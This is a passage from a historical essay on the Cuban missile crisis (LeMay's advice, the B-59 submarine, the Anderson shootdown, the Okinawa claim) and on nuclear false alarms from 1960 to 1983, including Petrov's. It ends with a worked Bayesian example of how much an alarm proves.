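LeMay was still pressing his case on the morning of Sunday 28 October, when Khrushchev gave way. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 28*, he told the other Chiefs, "I want to see the President later today," and hoped they would all come with him. Decades later, McNamara recalled LeMay telling Kennedy that the settlement was the greatest defeat in American history. The remark is often quoted, but its wording is doubtful because McNamara was recalling it so long afterwards. He also remembered LeMay saying that the United States should attack Cuba anyway.

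In the 1984 group interview, LeMay and other air force generals argued that Khrushchev withdrew because SAC could have destroyed the Soviet Union, and that Kennedy did not understand how strong his position was.

The numbers support LeMay on the balance of forces. By Norris's count, the United States could have sent more than 3,500 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, which had about 300 that might reach the United States. All but about 40 of those 300 were on bombers, and Norris thinks that American and Canadian air defences would probably have stopped every bomber. Gribkov said that Khrushchev and his advisers knew they were behind by about 17 to 1. Khrushchev ordered some of his ships to turn back the day after Kennedy's speech, and he did not move against Berlin. LeMay could reasonably argue that if Khrushchev was that weak, Kennedy could have demanded more.

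But Khrushchev was responding to a blockade, which LeMay had said would lead to war. Khrushchev might have behaved very differently after an air attack that killed Soviet soldiers. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces near Cuba, so he would have been at a disadvantage there even if the two sides' nuclear arsenals had been equal.

The American nuclear superiority that LeMay credited with ending the crisis may also have helped to cause it. Russell's air force history, *Cuban Missile Crisis*, says that Khrushchev turned to Cuba because he could not match the United States in nuclear weapons and wanted to change the balance.

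The American nuclear advantage was not large enough to make war acceptable to Kennedy. Even if American defences had stopped every bomber and an American first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of the 42 Soviet intercontinental missiles, four would have been left. Norris estimates that a one-megaton explosion in or near a city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people, so four such hits could have killed a million or more. LeMay had said he did not expect the Soviets to fight, but Kennedy had to consider what would happen if they did.

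The secret bargain over Turkey further weakens the generals' argument. Only a few White House aides knew about it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022), so the Pentagon's study of the crisis concluded that American power alone had forced the Soviets to back down. Kennedy had also traded away fifteen Jupiter missiles. LeMay's defenders can answer that the trade was unnecessary and small, since the Jupiters were obsolete and stood in the open where a sniper could disable them. Kennedy had already asked the Pentagon to look into removing them. Still, the Soviets got something in return for backing down, which a government simply surrendering to superior force does not usually get.

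Khrushchev claimed to have won. On 30 October he told Antonin Novotny, the Czechoslovak leader, that he had extracted a promise not to attack Cuba and that "this time we really were on the verge of war". He had an obvious motive to present a retreat as a success. But he had expressed the same fear in a private letter to Kennedy on 26 October, before any settlement, warning that neither of them could stop a war once it began. He probably feared both American superiority and losing control, and the two fears are hard to separate because American weapons were part of what made losing control so dangerous.

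### Vietnam

LeMay gave similar advice on Vietnam. President Johnson's civilian advisers favoured gradual pressure on North Vietnam, with limited bombing that could be increased if its government did not give in. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs drew up a list of 94 targets there, and LeMay wanted to hit them hard and quickly. He retired in February 1965, a month before Johnson began Rolling Thunder, a campaign of gradually increasing air attacks. It lasted more than three years and did not make North Vietnam abandon the war.

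The failure of gradual bombing does not show that a sudden attack would have worked, although LeMay's supporters take it as proof that he was right. North Vietnam had little industry to destroy and received most of its weapons from China and the Soviet Union. Johnson also feared that heavy bombing would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea. LeMay thought that risk was small, just as he had dismissed the danger to Berlin.

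The threat in LeMay's memoir to bomb North Vietnam "into the Stone Age" is, as printed, an ultimatum to stop its aggression or be bombed. In giving a warning, it is milder than the surprise attack he had urged on Kennedy. LeMay claimed that the phrase was Kantor's, but that does not fit well with his 1968 statement, made while running for vice president, that he had meant only that the United States was capable of such bombing.

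## Decisions by submarine officers, pilots and air defence commanders in October 1962

While LeMay and Kennedy argued about what to do, people far below them made decisions that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had ordered. The most dangerous day of the crisis was Saturday 27 October, the day before Khrushchev gave way. That evening, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

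### Submarine B-59

On 1 October four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded B-59, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also aboard.

American ships led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* found B-59 and followed it until its batteries were almost flat. To make it surface, destroyers dropped practice depth charges, which are loud but harmless. Under a procedure the US Navy had set on 24 October, four or five explosions meant that a submarine should surface heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the Soviet captains later said it never reached them, according to the National Security Archive. Peace News, a campaigning paper, claims instead in its summary of the historian Serhii Plokhy's book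 *Nuclear Folly* that B-59 did get the message before it dived on 25 October.

Even a submarine crew that knew the signal might have doubted it. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, recalled in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes. The tubes kept the grenades from going off until the cardboard fell apart deep underwater, next to the submarine. His account appears in an article on the National Security Archive's website.

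Vadim Orlov was a 25-year-old lieutenant who led B-59's radio intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he compares the experience to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and 60°C in the engine room. Carbon dioxide reached dangerous levels, and men on duty fainted one after another, "falling like dominoes". These conditions lasted about four hours.

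The rules gave Savitsky less freedom than people often suppose. Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, quoted written instructions that let a captain use conventional weapons on orders from the navy's commander-in-chief or if someone attacked his submarine. The captains also had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, above or below the waterline. The Americans had not holed B-59, so even these loose instructions did not yet allow Savitsky to fire the torpedo.

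He knew very little about events elsewhere. Contact with naval headquarters was unreliable, and the crews got most of their news from snatches of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense. According to Arkhipov, they learned that it had been on the verge of war only after returning home, when an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

### Four versions of what Savitsky did

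In Orlov's account, Savitsky broke down underwater, after an explosion much stronger than the earlier ones. Unable to reach Moscow, he shouted that the war might already have started while they were turning somersaults below. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. Orlov remembered him saying, "We will die, but we will sink them all." Then Savitsky got control of himself, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

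Other Soviet officers said the most dangerous moment came later, after B-59 had surfaced in the dark among the American ships. The National Security Archive (2022) compared their accounts when it published Arkhipov's talk in English. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky thought he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him.

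Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, and Viktor Mikhailov, its navigator, gave a slightly different version, which Peace News retells from Plokhy's book. In it, Savitsky did reach the control room and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo for firing at the destroyer *Cony*. The signaller following him got stuck, which kept Arkhipov on the bridge long enough to see the *Cony* flash an apology for an American aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov then shouted down to stop the preparations.

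| Witness | Where he was | What he said Savitsky ordered | What he said stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Underwater, to make the nuclear torpedo ready | Savitsky calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Ketov | Commanding submarine B-4 | On the surface, to dive and prepare the torpedo | A blocked stairway, then Arkhipov |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, below the tower | To prepare the torpedo, once underwater and again on the surface | Underwater, Savitsky changed his mind; on the surface, Arkhipov intervened |
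| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Nothing, though he "could have" ordered an emergency dive | Searchlights blinded Savitsky, and then it became clear that the plane was firing past the boat |

Arkhipov's account is the only one from a man who was on the tower, and it is the most guarded. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, searchlights that hurt the eyes, and more than 300 rounds of cannon fire. He said a captain might have dived at the first burst without thinking, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it. He never said that Savitsky gave such an order, and he did not mention his own part. He used the word "nuclear" only when repeating the title of a 1995 newspaper article that had brought the incident to light. He considered that article part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces,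 so he had a strong motive to leave things out.

American deck logs confirm the chase, the practice charges and B-59's surfacing on the evening of 27 October, but no document from the time confirms the order about the torpedo. The commanders' draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, does not mention an incident on B-59, and Russia has not released the main papers on the submarines' mission. Savitsky died without giving a public account. The other officers spoke decades later, most of them after the newspaper had printed the story, and Ketov was not on board. Still, the men on B-59 had no obvious reason to invent something that embarrassed their captain. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. It is uncertain whether this happened underwater, on the surface or both.

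An order to prepare a torpedo is also different from an order to fire it. The National Security Archive concludes that Savitsky's command never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This contradicts both Orlov, who says Savitsky gave that officer the order in person, and Peace News, which says the crew had to close the torpedo tube again.

### Did Arkhipov have a veto?

Popular accounts often describe three officers voting on whether to start a nuclear war, with Arkhipov alone voting no. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and Arkhipov refused. A researcher quoted in the article on the National Security Archive's website likewise said that two other officers would have had to confirm the order.

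But Orlov described a consultation, not a vote. According to the Archive, the oral instructions were addressed to the captains. The written rule that Arkhipov quoted mentions no second or third signature. Some unpublished order may have required one, but on the published evidence Arkhipov's influence came from his seniority, his calm and his presence beside Savitsky at the right time. That is a weaker safeguard than a formal veto, because another submarine might have had nobody like him aboard.

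Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". Twenty years later the Archive wrote more cautiously that Arkhipov had helped Savitsky avoid a potentially catastrophic decision. The later wording is better because, even if Savitsky had fired and destroyed American ships, Kennedy would still have had to choose how to respond. He would, however, have been under terrible pressure to use nuclear weapons.

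The danger went beyond one captain's temper. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded from interviews and Russian publications that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. The commanders' draft report includes a claim that the Americans fired a torpedo at another submarine, B-36, and missed because the submarine was diving so fast. If B-36's captain believed this, he had better grounds than Savitsky for thinking the war had begun.

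### The shooting down of Rudolf Anderson

That morning, hours before B-59 surfaced, Soviet officers in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Serhii Plokhy reconstructs the decision in Air & Space Forces Magazine from the recollections of the officers involved.

American jets had been flying low over Cuba for days, and General Leonid Garbuz, a deputy to the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, remembered the noise as "a psychic attack". On the evening of 26 October, Pliyev cabled Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if the Americans struck. His air defence crews spent the night waiting for an air attack, but none came. At about eight in the morning, he told the exhausted crews to fire only if the enemy attacked directly.

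Pliyev had the right to make this decision. His orders of 8 September, given in Malinovsky and Zakharov's *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), left the use of air defences to him as commander of Soviet forces in Cuba. According to Garbuz, Pliyev had forbidden anyone to shoot at American aircraft without his direct order. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, adds that the rules of engagement allowed Soviet troops to shoot down only planes that were attacking.

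Anderson's plane appeared on Soviet radar at 9:12. He flew across the island for more than an hour, taking photographs and ignoring radio requests to identify himself. Regimental commanders pressed the duty officer at the air defence headquarters in Camagüey for permission to fire, and he telephoned Pliyev's bunker near Havana. Pliyev, who had kidney disease and had been up all night, had gone to rest. General Stepan Grechko, his deputy for air defence, was on duty.

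Grechko knew that the U-2 was alone and not attacking anything. He also knew that its photographs would be in Washington within hours, and he thought an attack on the positions they showed might follow. When Garbuz arrived at about ten, Grechko told him that a "guest" had been circling for over an hour. As the plane turned back towards Guantánamo, Grechko announced that he had decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he said, and Garbuz agreed. The plane had by then disappeared from the radar, but it reappeared a few minutes later, while the order still stood, and two missiles brought it down.

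The generals could not reach their sick commander quickly enough, although nobody had cut their communications or attacked their headquarters. They decided that what they saw as a military necessity should override his order, and their decision led to a death in the confrontation.

The evidence is better than for B-59, because a Soviet memorandum from the next morning supports the main facts. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) states that the 507th Anti-aircraft Missile Regiment fired two missiles to keep the photographs out of American hands, but it names none of the officers responsible. The account of the conversation in the bunker comes from Garbuz's memory decades later, though he had little to gain by admitting that "We both were responsible."

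*Without a Warning* (2016), an article on the veterans' blog Station HYPO, suggests another motive for shooting Anderson down: he had flown over a battery of nuclear-capable cruise missiles. This is plausible, since Malinovsky's report lists Guantánamo on the plane's route and Pliyev's orders assigned a cruise missile regiment in eastern Cuba to strike the American base there. The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks Anderson might have photographed evidence of tactical weapons. But Garbuz remembered Grechko talking only about the Soviet positions in general.

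### Kennedy does not shoot back

Kennedy was meeting his advisers when McNamara brought the news. Taylor said a surface-to-air missile had hit the plane and the pilot's body was in the wreckage. "This is much more of an escalation by them, isn't it?" Kennedy asked. He could not see how Khrushchev's "decision" to shoot fitted with the letters Khrushchev had been sending him, and McNamara said he did not know how to interpret it either.

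Both were looking for a decision in Moscow that nobody there had made. Khrushchev seems to have been confused too. Kramer reports that Khrushchev wrongly believed Castro had ordered Soviet troops to fire, while his aide Oleg Troyanovsky remembered him being alarmed to hear that a middle-ranking Soviet commander had given the order.

Earlier that week Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a U-2 was shot down, they would attack the missile site responsible. Kennedy now postponed the attack. If he had gone ahead, American aircraft would have killed Soviet soldiers in retaliation for something their government had forbidden. Pliyev had also just promised Moscow that he would respond to an air strike with all his air defences.

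That evening Kennedy secretly offered to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Plokhy argues that the shootdown drove Kennedy to try harder for a settlement and was also a key factor in Khrushchev's decision to accept. It probably frightened both men, but Khrushchev had already demanded the trade in a letter that morning, so Anderson's death cannot fully explain the settlement. Grechko was trying to stop the photographs, not to frighten anyone into a settlement.

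The Soviet generals got off lightly. Malinovsky cabled Pliyev that he had been "too hasty".

### Charles Maultsby's flight

On the same Saturday, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying another U-2 from Alaska to the North Pole and back to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he lost his way and flew over Chukotka, the north-eastern tip of the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect him. Plokhy writes that officials in Washington were afraid the Soviets would mistake his flight for the final preparation for an attack.

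Blanton points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that the American fighters each carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles. These were part of the fighters' routine equipment, and nobody in Washington had chosen to send nuclear weapons to this encounter. Eisenhower had authorised such weapons in advance to stop Soviet bombers attacking the United States, which was very different from a chase near the Bering Strait.

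Maultsby did not know where he was for much of this time, and the Soviet pilots could not know that he was lost. Once he realised his mistake, he turned for Alaska, ran out of fuel, and glided to a landing. The Soviet and American fighters never met, so no pilot had to decide whether to use a nuclear missile, and the incident is poor evidence about anybody's restraint. The danger was that the American fighters carried nuclear weapons, which a pilot could have used to defend Maultsby or himself if a Soviet fighter had attacked.

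The flight certainly took place, since Khrushchev complained about it to Kennedy the next day, pointing out that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy replied that he regretted the incident. How close the fighters came to combat is much harder to establish.

### The claimed launch order on Okinawa

The American base on Okinawa, in southern Japan, had Mace cruise missiles with nuclear warheads. John Bordne, who had served there as an airman, claimed that in the early hours of 28 October his crew received a coded order to launch their missiles. Aaron Tovish published the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2015.

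In Bordne's telling, the codes in the message matched those the crews held, so the order was valid under the rules. But the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, noticed two things wrong. American forces were at DEFCON 2, and he expected a launch order only at DEFCON 1. Three of his crew's four missiles also had targets outside the Soviet Union, and he could not see why the United States would attack countries that had nothing to do with the crisis. Bassett delayed and telephoned for confirmation. When a lieutenant at another site wanted to go ahead, Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. Eventually the crews received a new message with orders to stand down.

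Two months after the story appeared, some other veterans of the missile force on Okinawa rejected it in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, saying that they knew of no such order and that the account did not match the procedures they had followed. Bassett had died in 2011 and could not respond. Bordne is the only witness who has publicly described the order under his own name, and no known log or message supports his account.

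Bordne's reference to DEFCON 2 also fits badly with the rest of the record, because that alert level applied to SAC, and the Okinawa missiles did not belong to SAC. He may have misremembered the number or heard about SAC's alert at the time. This does not disprove his story, since a mistaken message could have gone out and embarrassed officers could have hidden it. But the launch order remains unproven and should not count as a near miss alongside B-59.

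During the crisis, Kennedy asked for a new order forbidding crews abroad to launch nuclear missiles without his personal authorisation, even if the Soviets attacked them in reprisal for American action in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs replied that such instructions had already gone out and objected to sending another. According to History News Network's account of the tape, Kennedy insisted, "We don't want them firing without our knowing about it."

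### What Pliyev could do with nuclear weapons

Khrushchev had the same worry about Cuba, where Pliyev had nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads. The signed orders of 8 September left unclear who could release some of them. The medium-range missiles could be fired only on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missiles aimed at Guantánamo only on a signal from the General Staff. The orders assigned the Luna rockets, which had not yet arrived, to the infantry regiments without requiring such a signal, although a general clause reserved any decision to use Soviet forces in combat to the government. Malinovsky left unsigned a draft of the same date that would have given Pliyev more freedom.

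Soviet leaders returned to the question on the night of 22 October, while they waited for Kennedy's speech. The notes of their meeting, in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (1962), are terse and partly contradictory. Khrushchev said that he had wanted to intimidate the United States, not to start a war, and that the "tragic thing" was that the Americans could attack and the Soviets would respond. According to one line, Soviet forces would hold back all atomic weapons at first, but according to the next, they could use tactical ones if American troops landed from the air. Malinovsky urged his colleagues to wait until one in the morning, because acting sooner might give the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962) summarises the outcome as a postponement.

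The order that reached Pliyev was stricter than what Khrushchev had considered. *Telegram TROSTNIK (REED—USSR Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), sent at 23:30, ruled out using the medium-range missiles or any of "Beloborodov's cargo", the nuclear warheads in General Nikolai Beloborodov's charge.

According to Kramer, Pliyev cabled Moscow on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles, apparently after Castro had pressed him to prepare a nuclear strike. He asked Moscow to approve this and to let him ready the tactical missiles for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests. The next day, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, repeated the ban, listing the missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft it covered and demanding confirmation of receipt. The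 telegram is marked 16:30. If that is Moscow time, he sent it less than two hours before Pliyev's deputies ignored their orders about the U-2.

Historians disagree about whether the ban would have survived an invasion. Kramer thinks the safeguards worked well, because Pliyev could not have used a warhead without the cooperation of troops all along the chain of command. The National Security Archive gives more weight to the oral permission that commanders later claimed to have received, and thinks Soviet troops would very probably have fired tactical weapons in their first salvo.

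Anderson's death counts against Kramer's confidence, because two of Pliyev's own deputies had set aside a clear order after about an hour of pressure, although no American bombs had fallen. But the comparison is limited because the anti-aircraft missiles were ready on their launchers and Grechko could order them fired by telephone. To use a nuclear warhead, he would have needed Beloborodov's men to release it and move it to a launcher. The more time an invasion gave them to do that, the more the outcome would have depended on whether they obeyed Moscow.

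Khrushchev's settlement with Kennedy covered only weapons that could reach the United States, so it left out the tactical warheads in Cuba. Moscow at first intended to leave them there, and in early November Malinovsky told Pliyev that they would probably stay under his control. Anastas Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons. He changed his mind as Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American planes and told his envoy at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them.

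On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited giving nuclear weapons to other countries. He had most likely made the law up. Castro suggested hiding the warheads in caves, but Mikoyan refused, and the last of them left Cuba by ship on 1 December.

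## False warnings and the Able Archer exercise, 1960–1983

In the Cuban crisis, officers faced real ships and aircraft and had to judge what the other side intended. Officers watching for missiles knew only what their equipment reported, and several times between 1960 and 1983 it reported attacks that were not happening. One false warning came from a radar in Greenland, two from computers in Colorado and one from Soviet satellites. The satellite warning came six weeks before Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some analysts believe Soviet leaders mistook for the start of a war.

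### How a warning is made

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system worked at the time. Shortly after a launch, satellites compared the heat of the missile's engine with that of earlier Soviet launches, and radars then tracked the missile itself. Coastal radars could detect a submarine's missile within minutes, while the northern radars picked up a long-range missile several minutes after the satellites did. A submarine's missile could arrive in much less than the half-hour a long-range one took.

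A forest fire can look like a missile launch on a satellite's heat sensor. Radar can show that the alarm is false by detecting no missiles, but only once real ones would have climbed high enough for it to detect. Until then, an officer has only the satellite data to go on.

Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but the sensors might then miss a real launch. The same problem had appeared in a 1958 test of the Arctic radar line that watched for bombers. Wainstein and colleagues record that the search radars detected all 73 flights SAC aircraft made across the line. But those radars also raised about 9,750 alarms, most of them false, and a second type of radar gave up to four false alarms a minute, which led its operators to lose confidence in it.

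NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings, dealt with doubtful signals by telephone conference. In a "missile display conference", duty officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon's command posts compared what they could see. In 1979 they held 1,544 of these for routine reasons and 78 more to assess possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander still suspected a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Four took place between January 1979 and June 1980. One followed a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, and another began when a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. The president joined only at the third level, a "missile attack conference", and nobody had called one by October 1980.

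### The moon over Greenland

In 1960 the United States had no warning satellites and relied on a new radar at Thule, Greenland, which could give about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. On 5 October the radar reported an attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon, but officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

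A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. Unless the designers have allowed for this, the computer may match the old echo to a recent pulse and place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be.

In the usual telling, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader was there. Slemon had no other kind of sensor to check the radar against, so he judged its warning by what he knew of politics.

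### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, by the National Security Archive's count. NORAD had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data had somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

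Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. Radar sites had detected nothing either. Relations with Moscow were getting worse, but there was no immediate confrontation. Officers had been sceptical from the start, and NORAD's briefers later told Senator Hart that they had almost immediately seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. They had also asked for a separate computer for running tests, but there was no money for it.

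President Carter heard nothing at the time, though his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have come close to telling him. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 missiles were on their way. Odom then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

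Brzezinski may have had the wrong alarm in mind. Odom listened to the conference call during the false warning of 3 June 1980 and found it "eerie", according to his notes, which the National Security Archive published in 2020. That warning began at 2:26 a.m., which fits a call at three, and a total of 2,200 looks like the kind of number the June fault produced.

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about it. The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting. He warned other American officials that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that their "complacency" about them disturbed him.

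### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them a test message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, and it sent different errors to different command posts.

SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more eighteen seconds later. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. When the display cleared, he told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. Then SAC's screens showed long-range missiles, and the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

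Within minutes all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the data at SAC and the Pentagon showed different attacks. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. One of the routine steps that followed was to prepare the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. It took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was happening, and it stayed up for several hours.

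Three days later, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault and produced another false attack warning. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that afternoon, records that some SAC crews started their engines again, but this time nobody called a threat assessment conference.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. In July he reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater also praised the people involved and said the country had in no way come close to nuclear war. They thought it was prudent to start the bombers' engines because the planes might have only minutes to escape, and said many further orders would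 have been needed before any bomber attacked.

Officers' ability to recognise a false warning depended heavily on having other data to check it against. SAC received satellite and coastal radar data directly, so its officers could see that the message from NORAD was wrong. Before June, their instructions were to alert the bombers at any sign of attack; afterwards, the rules usually told them to compare the two sources first. NORAD's own officers had not been able to see what their computer was sending to everyone else.

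Scott Sagan thought that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for the alarms of 1979 and 1980 to avoid admitting that they had designed the system badly. He pointed out that either alarm might have turned out worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. When journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces reacting to a false warning and reacted in turn, a defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

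### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board, and the United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in Western Europe.

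Petrov's job was to judge whether the warning was real and report to his superiors. He could not launch anything. The computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, so his superiors already had it when he reported that it was false, although The Conversation praises him for breaching protocol by not informing them.

He later gave several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, because the other side would have more than enough left to retaliate. He also did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because missiles would have needed time to come into view. He admitted that he had partly guessed, and Physics Today calls his judgement a hunch.

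The usual explanation of the fault is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The satellites looked at the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up, which made the reflections look like rocket engines.

Petrov is often called the man who saved the world, and Physics Today writes that his alarm "nearly led to nuclear war". Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces and helped write the 2000 account, disagrees. He points out that the alarm would have passed through at least three more command centres, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only the top leadership could have ordered a launch, and Podvig is sure that nobody would have done so on satellite data alone. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, adds that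 the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement straight away, and argues that officers who expected an American attack would have challenged it.

Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. His superiors would have had a satellite alarm that a trained officer had judged real and, by Miles's estimate, at most 25 minutes to respond. They could have waited for the radars, which would have shown nothing. Petrov made a good decision, but a report of an attack would probably have frightened his superiors for a quarter of an hour without leading to war.

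| Date | Cause | Time before officers judged it false | Who knew | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Radar echoes from the moon | Short | NORAD | Khrushchev was in New York, by the usual account |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | About six minutes | NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon, but not Carter | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | Minutes | The same command posts and senior officers; Carter learned later | Sensors showed nothing and the screens disagreed |
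| 26 September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Minutes | Petrov and his superiors, up to the General Staff | Petrov's judgement, which the General Staff accepted |

### How much an alarm proves

An officer who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. This depends on the quality of the sensors and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, combines the two.

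Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors catch 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and that in quiet times the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. Ten million such nights would include 100 attacks, of which the sensors would catch 99. They would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of all alarms would be real.

Over ten million nights of severe crisis, each with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, there would be 100,000 attacks. The same sensors would catch 99,000 of them and produce 9,900 false alarms on the other 9.9 million nights. An alarm would now mean a 91% chance of attack.

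The small number of missiles was another clue for Petrov. Suppose the system would show only five missiles in 1 of every 100 real attacks, but in 1 of every 2 false alarms. Seeing five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, so it would divide the odds of an attack by 50.

| Chance of an attack | Quiet night | Night of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.001% | 1% |
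| After the alarm | About 1% | About 91% |
| After seeing that it shows only five missiles | About 0.02% | About 17% |

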